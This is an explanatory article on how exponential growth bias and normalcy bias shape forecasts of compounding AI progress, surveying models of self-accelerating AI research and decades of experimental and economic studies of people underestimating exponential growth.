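# How exponential growth bias and normalcy bias affect judgments of compounding AI progress

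## Compounding growth, self-accelerating AI research and the biases in question

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that compound, meaning they grow by a constant percentage each period. Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of a threat outside one's experience. Economists and psychologists have studied exponential growth bias mostly in borrowing, saving and epidemics, while research on normalcy bias has mostly covered floods, storms and evacuations. Both biases are now relevant to AI because some measures of what AI systems can do have compounded for several years, and a number of AI researchers and companies warn of a situation nobody has experienced, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

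A forecast of slow progress may prove correct, and people also overestimate progress when they extend a trend too far. Knowing how the possible growth curves differ, and how long they look alike, helps to tell a biased forecast from a sound one.

### Linear growth, exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows linearly when it rises by the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it rises by the same percentage, called its growth rate. A constant growth rate implies a constant doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. For modest rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so savings that earn 2% a year double in about 35 years, and savings that earn 7% double in about ten. Both accounts grow exponentially, so exponential growth is not necessarily fast.

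As a hypothetical example, suppose the best AI system today can complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, up from 5 hours four months ago. (Researchers call this length a time horizon and attach a success rate to it, often 50%.) This increase can be described as either adding 5 hours or doubling. If the time horizon keeps growing by 5 hours every four months, it will reach 40 hours in two years, about one working week. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in two years, a 64-fold increase to 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks.

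Linearizing means forecasting a compounding quantity as if it rose by the same amount each period. Here, the linear forecast ends up too low by a factor of sixteen. The error is hard to notice at first. After four months the forecast is 15 hours and the true value is 20, a gap someone could attribute to noisy measurement. After a year the forecast is 25 hours and the true value is 80.

Real processes do not double forever. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of a nutrient, and then their numbers level off. This path is called an S-curve, or a sigmoid or logistic curve. In its simplest form, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so a quantity halfway to its ceiling grows at half its original rate. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the example's forecast for eight months from now would be 39 hours instead of 40, but its forecast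 for two years from now would be about 390 hours instead of 640. The ceiling is almost impossible to estimate from data on the early part of an S-curve.

Charts of compounding quantities often use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. An increase from 10 to 20 hours takes up as much height as an increase from 320 to 640. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. Linear growth appears as a curve that gradually flattens, as does an S-curve near its ceiling. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking. The scale makes changes in the growth rate easier to see, but it also makes a gain of 320 hours look no bigger than a gain of 10.

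The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of axis. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of chess players. An Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so the claim that AI progress is exponential is incomplete without the quantity being measured.

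### When the doubling time shrinks

Under exponential growth, a quantity adds more in each period, but its doubling time stays the same. In self-accelerating growth, the doubling time gets shorter. If, in the same example, the next doubling takes four months, as the last one did, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before it, the following doublings take 3.2 months, then 2.56, then about 2.05. These intervals form a geometric series that sums to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months.

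In hours, the four paths from the same starting point compare as follows:

| Months from now | Adds 5 hours every four months | Doubles every four months | Each later doubling 20% shorter | Levels off at 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 20 | 40 | about 50 | 39 |
| 12 | 25 | 80 | about 170 | 75 |
| 16 | 30 | 160 | about 1,500 | 139 |
| 20 | 35 | 320 | no finite value | 244 |
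| 24 | 40 | 640 | no finite value | 393 |

A forecaster with no exponential growth bias who projects the four-month doubling time correctly would expect 80 hours in a year and 160 hours in sixteen months. If the doubling time is shrinking, her forecast is half the true value at the end of the year and about a ninth of it four months later. She compounds correctly but wrongly assumes that the rate will hold. People may be able to project a rate well and still be poor at noticing that it has changed.

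The entries without a finite value are a reason to be cautious about the model. Ord uses an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that research doubles the speed of computers in two years, and that AI running on those computers then takes over the research. Each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one, so the later doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits within four years. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects computer speed to become infinite. They expect the model to stop fitting before then, much as an exponential model of bacterial growth stops fitting when food runs low.

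Ord's own argument concerns the generation time, his term for the time it takes to complete one round of the feedback loop, for instance to design, train and deploy a new AI system. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any given period, and each round can add only a finite amount. Growth can then still outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on would be an example. Ord thinks it plausible that an acceleration would pass through phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, a period of shrinking doubling times, a new and faster exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally a levelling off. A forecaster who had seen data only from the middle phases could overestimate or underestimate later growth.

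### How AI research could accelerate itself

AI research is self-accelerating when AI's contribution to it speeds up AI progress, which in turn increases that contribution. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), 22 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, describe the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Better AI systems do more of the research, and do it faster, which amounts to a larger research staff that produces still better systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, such as more efficient ways of training a model on the same chips, because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

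A feedback loop shortens doubling times only if it is strong enough. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next chips. Suppose software scores 100 on some efficiency scale and improves by 10 points a month, a growth rate of 10%. When it reaches 200, the researchers have better AI to help them, but they have also used up the easier ideas. If they now manage 15 points a month, the growth rate has dropped to 7.5% and the doubling time is longer. At 20 points the rate is still 10% and growth is exponential. At 26 points the rate has risen to 13% and the doubling time is shorter.

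Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much the flow of new improvements rises, through all routes combined, when the existing level of efficiency rises by 1%. If the flow rises by more than 1%, the growth rate increases as efficiency does. They call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power. AI progress can also speed up because companies hire more people and buy more chips, so a falling doubling time may have little to do with AI's own contribution. Their rough calibration puts the present feedback below the threshold, though strengthening.

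Chan and colleagues estimate how fast such a process could run in a case similar to the invented one above. They assume that AI does all AI research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Under their central estimates, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

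The 76% is the weak point because it rests on historical estimates for three subfields of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval extends below the value at which growth stops accelerating. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew quickly during the years those estimates cover, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware. Other omissions, such as improvements made to a model after its main training run, bias the estimates in the opposite direction.

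Outside the idealised case, bottlenecks slow research down. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and some experiments need large amounts of computing power however clever the researchers are. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that has not got faster limits the pace of the whole. If AI made nine tenths of a research project instantaneous and left the last tenth unchanged, the project would go only ten times faster. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives a small example. As the company's engineers used AI to write far more code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

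Part of the public disagreement about whether the process has begun is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. By the loosest definition, it began some time ago. By the strictest, which is Anthropic's, it had not happened when the company published its essay in June 2026.

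The answer matters because institutions need time to prepare. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish and would come too late if governments began only once the capabilities had arrived. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced systems, and notes that the inspection regimes for earlier technologies took decades to build. In the invented example, a government that plans for systems with a horizon of 160 hours but needs sixteen months to bring a rule into force could end up regulating systems with a horizon of 1,500 hours. Planning for an acceleration that never comes has drawbacks too. Chan and colleagues mention delayed benefits and the danger that a government uses its new powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

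### The biases

*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) adopts the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively." In the example, the bias would lead a person who accepts that the quantity doubles every four months to guess 40 or 100 hours, when doubling gives 640. The error tends to produce underestimates. People can make it without wanting a particular outcome, and according to Berg and colleagues, even those with advanced training in mathematics do.

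Normalcy bias is the tendency to give a threat too little weight, despite a warning, because the threat is unfamiliar. For example, a householder who has never seen the river flood hears a flood warning and assumes that the evening will end like any other. Someone can show the same bias by calculating the 640 hours correctly and then carrying on as if the figure didn't matter. Doubting a warning is not in itself a bias, since many warnings prove false and past experience is evidence. Like exponential growth bias, normalcy bias tends to cause underestimation, in this case of the danger and the need to act.

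Extrapolative expectations are forecasts that project recent change into the future, often further than the underlying process warrants. Economists use the term for investors who expect a share price to keep rising because it has been rising. Such forecasts can be too high. A person who projects the steady doubling gets 640 hours after two years, but if growth follows the S-curve with its ceiling of 1,000, the correct figure is 393. The forecasts are too low when doubling times are shrinking, as with the forecaster who expected 160 hours and saw 1,500.

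A number alone is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster is biased. One person may forecast 390 hours because she expects a chip shortage, a reason others can check, while another may reach the same figure because 640 sounded absurd.

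## How people extrapolate exponential growth in experiments

In the 1975 paper *Misperception of exponential growth*, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate by intuition where it would stand five years later. The figures are the first five powers of e (about 2.718), rounded to whole numbers, so the index grows by about 172% a year and doubles roughly every eight months. At that rate it would reach 22,026 after five more years, but nine in ten subjects gave less than half of that.

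Most subjects probably missed by much more. Someone who adds the index's last increase, 93, five more times gets 613. The formula Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers gives roughly 400 for a typical subject.

### Longer series, duckweed and falling series

Wagenaar then looked for conditions under which people extrapolate better. He and his colleague Han Timmers treated extrapolation as two steps, finding the rule behind the figures and then applying it, and suspected that subjects went wrong in the first. When subjects worked forward one year at a time, they multiplied by the same factor at every step, as exponential growth requires, but the factor was too small.

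In Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people underestimated growth more when they saw more figures. The study gave 128 psychology undergraduates three, five or seven figures from the same stretch of growth. For example, some saw 3, 20, 148, and others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. They had 20 seconds per problem to estimate the value after a further period, "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Typical answers were far too low in every group, and estimates from three figures were about three times as high as estimates from seven. On the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the data, a typical estimate for the example series is about 780 from three figures, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Continued exponential growth would give about 8,100.

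Wagenaar and Timmers attribute this to people judging growth by the first few differences between neighbouring figures. The first difference is 17 in the short version of the series and 2 in the long version. The subjects who saw only three figures had no better sense of the growth rate, since their answers responded to it as weakly as everyone else's. They were just more willing to name a big number, from what Wagenaar and Timmers describe as a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number".

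The same thing happened in experiments without numbers, in which subjects watched duckweed spread over a pond. More views of the pond led to lower extrapolations. The subjects seem to have relied on only three or four samples of what they saw, however many views they had.

Presenting growth as a falling series did help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar point out that a growing quantity often has a shrinking counterpart. Population growth reduces the land available per person, and rising prices reduce the petrol that a dollar buys. The counterpart of the pollution index would run 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and its value five years later is 3. Timmers and Wagenaar tested 35 students in two groups on falling series of this type. In the group that predicted the value five years on, about a quarter extrapolated correctly, and the median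 subject took account of more than half of the true rate, compared with about a fifth in the 1975 experiment. The other group estimated when the series would reach a given level and did better still, with even the third-quartile answers at most two years out.

Part of this improvement comes from the smaller range of possible answers, not from a better understanding of growth. A falling series cannot go below zero, so every sensible answer to the example lies between 0 and 403, while a rising series leaves room for an error of 20,000. Timmers and Wagenaar make the same point by comparing the rising series to a weight too heavy for anyone to lift, which cannot show who is stronger.

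Their results also count against the idea that people simply extend a straight line. The last drop in the example was 694, so a straight line from 403 would give a negative number next. Subjects must have used something like a ratio, at least when the series was falling.

Graphs showed the same difference, though less strongly. Timmers and Wagenaar drew 72 charts that each held one rising and one falling curve, placed so that both would reach the edge at the same moment, and asked 27 students which would reach it first. The students chose the falling curve in 67% of the judgments. The preference was strong for the fastest growth rates and absent for the slowest.

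### Formulas for the error

Researchers have proposed several formulas for the size of the underestimate, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set them side by side. Suppose a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ per period. After t periods it has reached

κ(1 + ρ)^t.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula for what people believe is

ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt),

where β lies between 0 and 1 and α is at least 1. The β shrinks the exponent. A person with a β of 0.2 reacts to ten periods of growth as if there had been two. The α raises the whole estimate and stands for the willingness to name large numbers. (In their own papers, Wagenaar and his colleagues usually applied α afresh at every step.) An unbiased person has a value of 1 for both. Stango and Zinman use the special case in which α is 1, so that β alone measures the bias.

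The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff mix the true curve with a straight line. If w is a weight between 0 and 1, the believed value is

wκ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − w)κ(1 + ρt).

A person with a weight of 1 is accurate, and a person with a weight of 0 believes that growth is linear.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles six times reaches 64. A straight-line extrapolation, which adds 1 in each period, reaches 7. At a weight of 0.5, Levy and Tasoff's formula gives the average of the two, 35.5. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1, gives 2^(0.2 × 6), or about 2.3.

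| Doublings | True value | Straight line | Mixture, weight 0.5 | Shrunken exponent, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 35.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 517.5 | 4 |

In the earlier example of a time horizon that grows from 10 to 640 hours in two years by repeated doubling, the mixture gives 355 hours and the shrunken exponent gives 23. The 23 hours is below both the 70 hours on the straight line and the 40 hours that come from repeating the last increase of 5 hours. People often describe exponential growth bias as linear thinking, but an exponent shrunk this far underestimates growth more than a linear forecast does.

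The choice of formula matters most for long forecasts. A person with a weight of 0.5 always estimates at least half of the true value, however many doublings there are. With a shrunken exponent, the estimate as a share of the true value keeps falling, to about 4% after six doublings and 0.4% after ten in the table.

Neither formula gives a fixed number that applies to every problem. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked Swiss university students outside science and engineering to estimate how many people would be infected after 30 days in a country with 974 infections. Students given the daily growth rate did worse than those given the same growth as a doubling time. Among students given the rate, the median answer at 9% a day was 5,000, and the correct answer is about 13,000. At 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000, and the correct answer is about a million.

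Both medians are above the straight-line estimates of about 3,600 and 8,600. To reproduce the medians, Levy and Tasoff's weight would have to be about 0.15 for the slower epidemic and 0.006 for the faster one. With an α of 1, β would have to be 0.63 and 0.39, respectively. The same students would therefore look moderately biased on one question and severely biased on the other, so a β of 0.2 from a pollution-index experiment is a poor guide to how far the public would misjudge some other trend.

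### Whether the formulas describe thinking

Schonger and Sele distinguish *as-is* models, which are meant to describe how people think, from *as-if* models, which only predict their answers. They consider all of these formulas as-if models, so a formula that multiplies the exponent by 0.2 does not imply that a student with 20 seconds to answer does that calculation.

Wagenaar and his colleagues took the constant multiplier in the year-by-year task as direct evidence that subjects use the right rule with the wrong growth rate. The psychologist Gregory Jones disagreed, and his argument with them ran for years. In *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984), he discusses an experiment by Gideon Keren, who had adopted Wagenaar's formula. Keren told subjects in Canada that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation over the period was 70%. He asked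 them to predict the price 13 years later at the same rate of inflation. The correct price is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70.

Wagenaar's formula can reproduce the $20.70 only if the current price is $5.73 instead of $3.00 and the period is 2.43 years instead of 13. Jones found this implausible because the subjects had been given the right price, rate and number of years, and had no reason to substitute others. There was also no evidence that they were working through an exponential calculation at all.

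Jones proposes instead that people see a series as the simplest polynomial that suits it. For a series that rises faster and faster, that is a quadratic, in which each increase is larger than the one before by a fixed amount. A quadratic soon falls behind any exponential. Fitted to Keren's four prices, it gives $55.40 after 13 years, which is well over twice the median answer of $20.70 but much closer to it than $2,971 is. Repeating the last increase of $1.24 thirteen times gives $19.12, which is closer still. The median therefore doesn't show which method the subjects used, or whether they all used the same one.

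Results from both longer series and falling series are evidence against Jones's polynomial explanation. A polynomial that fits more points exactly contains higher powers and climbs faster. If subjects extended the simplest polynomial through all their data, their answers to Wagenaar and Timmers's example should have risen from 737 with three figures to 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven. Instead, the answers fell as subjects saw more figures. For falling series, Timmers and Wagenaar note that any polynomial fitted to the data would overstate the decline, whereas most of their subjects understated it.

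Keren's comparison of two countries supports Jones's model. Canadian subjects, who had lived with low inflation, gave estimates below the quadratic, while Israeli subjects, who had recently lived through high inflation, gave estimates above it. Jones argues that his model predicts this difference, because experience should teach people that prices can grow faster than a quadratic. However, he made the prediction after Keren had published the results, and it concerns only the direction of the difference.

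Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that several studies had documented the underestimation well, but that the mental computation behind it was less clear. The computation matters for forecasting because it determines how to correct the error. Someone who extrapolates exponentially at too low a rate needs a better sense of the rate, but someone who extrapolates with a quadratic is using the wrong kind of curve and will fall further behind however carefully they estimate its coefficients.

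### Extrapolating from graphs

In the 1975 experiments, subjects extrapolated less accurately from graphs than from numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar estimated that β was about 0.20 for most subjects with numerical series and 0.04 with curves, so subjects shown a curve hardly responded to its growth rate.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people. They varied whether the trend was linear or exponential, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, how noisy the data were, and whether people answered by pointing to a position or naming a number. If people in earlier studies underestimated growth only because they were reluctant to say a large number, the error should disappear when they point instead.

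People underestimated noisy exponential growth in both response formats. They extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias, so the underestimation does not come from extrapolation in general. It was smaller when the data had no noise, when the axis was logarithmic, and among people who knew more mathematics.

Ciccione and colleagues could explain the data with a biased ideal-observer model. The observer makes the best possible use of the data, except that it occasionally mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic. The model uses Jones's curve in a weaker form, since people would see a quadratic only some of the time.

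Jones's own figures show how easily that could happen. His quadratic for Keren's prices gives $0.62, $1.01, $1.79 and $2.99, all within three cents of the true prices of $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00. With a little noise in the prices, nobody could tell the two curves apart, yet 13 years later the quadratic reaches about $55 and the exponential nearly $3,000. Anyone who extends a short, noisy record of AI time horizons by eye faces the same difficulty.

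Results for logarithmic axes are more mixed. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment from the Covid-19 pandemic, 122 people each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated growth most on linear axes and in the later stages of the epidemic, and much less on logarithmic axes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with a linear axis also predicted too little growth, but people with a logarithmic axis predicted too much.

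The two papers agree that the type of axis changes people's forecasts but disagree on the direction of the effect, which may be because of how people read the scale. On a logarithmic axis, people have to extend a straight line, which they do well, and then read a value off an axis where the small marks between 100 and 1,000 are unevenly spaced. *Is my visualization better than yours?* confirmed earlier findings that people read those marks as if the scale were linear. The linear axis was much easier for describing what a graph already showed, and its users got around 90% of those questions right. But when they had to compare curves and predict their growth, around 40% chose the wrong answer.

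### The reassessment of the 1975 study

Citations of Wagenaar and Sagaria's paper rose steeply during the Covid-19 pandemic, and by January 2022 other researchers had cited it at least 320 times. Hamann re-examined the paper in *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022) and judged it seriously flawed. He also blames later researchers for repeating its errors for decades instead of reading it critically. He sees the episode as a reminder that experienced, well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential dynamics too.

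Jones had criticized the study's benchmark long before. Wagenaar and Sagaria called 22,026 the correct answer, but they had not told their subjects that the index grew by a constant percentage. Jones argued that no continuation of a series is correct unless the subjects know the rule that produced it. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through the study's five figures, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and reaches 4,353 in the target year, about a fifth of the exponential value. By the study's standard, a subject who gave that answer would have grossly underestimated the growth.

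Subjects had to recognise a constant growth factor even though rounding made the ratios between successive figures 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69. In Wagenaar and Timmers's later experiment, twelve of the sixteen problems were fillers with a constant of about 100, 200 or 300 added to the exponential series. Subjects who had just worked through several of these had little reason to expect a purely exponential series.

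The objection also applies to AI forecasts. Someone who makes a low forecast after seeing five past measurements of a time horizon may have inferred a different curve. She may also expect growth to level off, which is often a sensible assumption about real trends. In the laboratory, the instruction about uninhibited growth ruled out that assumption.

The underestimation found in 1975 holds up, because it also appears in experiments that remove Jones's objection. Keren's subjects knew that inflation was 70% and would stay there, and their median answer was still less than a hundredth of the correct price. When Schonger and Sele told students that infections grew by 26% a day, 90% of them gave too low a number. The size of the error has been less consistent, varying with the number of figures, the direction of the series, the type of graph and the growth rate.

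These experiments leave open how much of the error comes from misunderstanding growth and how much from difficulty with arithmetic. The 26% question requires multiplying 1.26 by itself thirty times without a calculator, so someone who understands compounding could still guess poorly. To separate arithmetic from conceptual errors, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave participants tasks of graded complexity and offered them help with the arithmetic at a price. The amount participants would pay had little relation to how much the help would have improved their answers. Schonger and Sele's students were similarly poor at judging their own answers. In the growth-rate group, 83% believed that most of the others had answered too low, and nine in ten of them had done so themselves.

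## Exponential growth bias in saving, borrowing and epidemics

People in laboratory studies of exponential growth bias usually answer quickly, without a calculator and with little at stake. Households taking out a loan have more time, more to lose and the option of asking an expert, so they might avoid the bias. Economists have tested this by studying household finances. During the Covid-19 pandemic, other researchers looked for the bias in people's judgments of the epidemic and in the precautions they took.

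### Borrowing and saving

*Exponential growth bias and household finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) reports that 98% of people guessed too low when they had to infer a loan's interest rate from the amount borrowed and the repayments. The data came from American households' answers to the Survey of Consumer Finances in 1977 and 1983. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in twelve monthly instalments of $100. The interest rate is about 2.9% a month, or 35% a year before compounding. This is higher than the 20% that the extra $200 suggests, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

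Stango and Zinman found that households with a larger bias had more short-term debt relative to their income, kept a smaller share of their assets in stocks and had lower net worth. However, Levy and Tasoff (2012) note in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that Stango and Zinman measured the bias with a single survey question and offered no reward for a correct answer.

Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans several financial questions online and paid them for accurate answers. Participants could use a spreadsheet or ask a friend. Each person received an accuracy score from 0 (ignores interest on interest) to 1 (compounds correctly). About a third scored 0, the median was 0.53, and 96% scored below 1. Under the version of Levy and Tasoff's formula used in this study, a person with the median score would expect $100 invested at 7% to become about $560 after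 40 years. Simple interest would give $380, and the correct figure is about $1,500.

A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 62% more savings among people of similar income, education and age. This compares the two ends of the scale, and the median person scores about halfway between them. Scores were unrelated to age or education, so schooling is unlikely to explain the link, and people do not seem to grow out of the bias.

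The link between the bias and lower saving could still have other causes. Someone who enjoys managing money may both save more and do better on a financial quiz. Saving may also teach people about compounding, so the bias may partly result from not saving. Foltice and Langer, in *Exponential growth bias matters*, tested undergraduates at a leading American university and found that those already in debt made more biased estimates of savings, while those who had used savings products were less biased. These results would fit either direction of causation.

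McKenzie and Liersch (2011) also found in experiments that people underestimate how much compounding adds to savings. In *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, Goda, Levy and colleagues measured exponential growth bias along with present bias, a tendency to favour the present over the future in a way people later regret or reverse. Both biases predicted how much a broad sample of Americans had saved for retirement, even after controls for their circumstances. If the relationship is causal, removing the two biases together would raise retirement savings by 12%, or by as much as 70% after a correction for measurement error. The correction raises the estimate because a few quiz questions measure a person's bias imperfectly, and random measurement errors make the link between bias and savings look weaker than it is.

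A laboratory experiment by Levy and Tasoff gives better evidence of how the bias affects spending. Their subjects fed a simulated dog over six days and earned more money the better they spread the food over that time. They knew their income and the interest rates, could borrow and save, and had no calculator. When interest applied on only one day, so nothing compounded, they overspent slightly at the start. When the rate was 75% every day, they spent far too much early on, and many went bankrupt.

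Overspending was worst when income arrived at the end. With interest at 75%, an income of 500 on the last day is worth about 30 on the first, but someone who ignores compounding would value it at about 105 and borrow accordingly. Subjects did not improve with practice. Few people ever face interest rates this high, so the experiment is better evidence of the mistake's direction than of its size in ordinary budgets.

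### Epidemics

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, people understated the growth by 45.7%.

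People can therefore overestimate the size of a problem and still underestimate its growth. Someone might similarly overrate what AI systems could do a year ago and underrate how fast they have improved since. In this study, conservatives' estimates started higher than liberals' and rose less steeply. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump playing down the virus, although it is not obvious why his emphasis on low case numbers would lead people to guess higher ones.

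Participants saw no case counts before they guessed, so a flat line of guesses doesn't necessarily mean that someone misunderstood growth. They may have known only that the country had tens of thousands of cases and given a similar number for every day. Separate experiments tested whether correcting the error changes support for restrictions.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, recruited 334 people from 43 countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw an unnamed country's actual case counts for three successive weeks and predicted the next two, with a bonus for any prediction within 5% of the true count. For the later phase of the outbreaks, the true counts averaged 17,450 in the fourth week and 55,934 in the fifth, while the median predictions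 were 9,500 and 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth up to the fourth week and 46% of the growth up to the fifth. The predictions still curved upwards, so most people were not simply extending a straight line.

Some of this shortfall may have little to do with the bias. Banerjee and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual epidemics, which did not grow at a constant rate. Between the fourth and fifth weeks, average counts rose about sixfold in the early-phase data and about threefold in the later-phase data. Even someone who compounded the past growth rate perfectly could have missed by a wide margin.

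In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the median participant missed about 57% of the growth in countries with 1,000 cases or more, compared with about 35% in countries with fewer than 100. The difference remained after controls for age, education, income and other factors. One might expect people to judge an epidemic better after living through more of it, and Banerjee and colleagues found the result perplexing. They could only speculate that hope, or public messages that the end was near, had played a part. The study compared people in different countries rather than following the same people over time. Still, the result contrasts with Keren's earlier finding that Israelis who had lived through high inflation gave higher estimates than Canadians.

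The paper's abstract links the bias to "markedly reduced compliance" with safety measures, but the link to people's own precautions is weak. The compliance index combined participants' reports of how often they washed their hands, wore masks, avoided gatherings and took other precautions. Going from a perfect forecast to a forecast of no further growth corresponded to a drop of 0.38 in the index, less than a quarter of its standard deviation. The estimate was only marginally significant with controls and not significant without them. On its own, this measure of bias accounted for less than 1% of the variation in compliance. A larger bias was somewhat more clearly associated with finding it acceptable for others to break the rules and with being satisfied with the government. A generally optimistic outlook could produce all of these associations.

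Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see a graph or the raw numbers, which makes this comparison more reliable. Those who saw a graph missed 48% of the growth on average, and those who saw the numbers missed 37%. The difference was in the same direction in the 1975 experiments.

Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, tested the link between exponential growth bias and social distancing with more controls. They surveyed about 900 people in seven American states several times between May and July 2020, asking how often and why they left home and whether they kept six feet from others. People with more of the bias reported less distancing, even after controls for income, education, attitudes to risk, patience and cognitive skills. Demographic characteristics were stronger predictors. The participants were mostly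 women, and their average household income was about $116,000. Nikolov and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal or generalising from their sample.

The bias predicts some behaviour in both finance and epidemics after controlling for other factors, but the epidemic studies are few and rely on self-reports. By February 2022, Berg and colleagues had found only about a dozen eligible studies of the bias in infectious diseases, and the studies differed too much in method to combine statistically.

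### Whether people know they make the error

People who knew that their intuition about growth was poor could use a calculator or ask for advice. Cordes and colleagues measured this awareness in 76 German business students who had learned about compound interest in their first year. The students answered 14 questions about household finance without a calculator and estimated the probability that each answer was within 10% of the correct one. On average they put this probability at 37%, but only 8% of the answers were that close. On questions about a future value, the median answer was 54% too low.

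The students then answered the same questions with a calculator. On the simplest questions, such as the future value of an investment, the share of answers within 10% of the correct value rose from 11% to 89%, so most of their error on these questions came from arithmetic and not from misunderstanding growth. On the hardest questions, such as the value of a savings plan with yearly contributions, the calculator raised the share only from 2% to 10%, and the students still gave themselves a 59% chance of being close.

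These students were unusually numerate and had been given a calculator. Levy and Tasoff's online sample could use any tool they liked and still underestimated growth, perhaps because many did not think they needed one. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff offered to sell subjects the correct answers. The subjects' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 for the right answer. Levy and Tasoff took this as a sign that the subjects did not know how wrong they were. Their later paper, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), reports that people also overrate their ability to answer such questions with a spreadsheet.

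Overconfidence does not always make people refuse help. Cordes and colleagues found that students would pay €8.52 on average for the calculator, more than the €7.04 it earned them. Their offers depended mostly on how unsure they felt and barely on how useful the calculator was to them. People who feel sure of an intuitive forecast, whether of savings or of AI time horizons, are the least likely to check it.

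Goda and colleagues found that people who were unaware of their biases had saved less for retirement, even after accounting for the effect of the biases themselves.

### When neglecting compounding makes forecasts too high

In the examples so far, ignoring compounding led to estimates that were too low, but it can make them too high when growth is volatile. In *Hidden skewness* (2016), Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues told students in Berlin about an asset that starts at 100 and either gains 70% or loses 60% in each of twelve periods, with equal probability. They asked the students for its most likely final value. The students could win €20 if at least one of 100 simulated outcomes came within 1 of their answer.

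A 70% gain and a 60% loss together multiply the investment by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, a 32% loss. The most likely result is six gains and six losses, which leaves 100 × 0.68⁶, or about 10. Among the students, 87% guessed too high, and half guessed more than 120.

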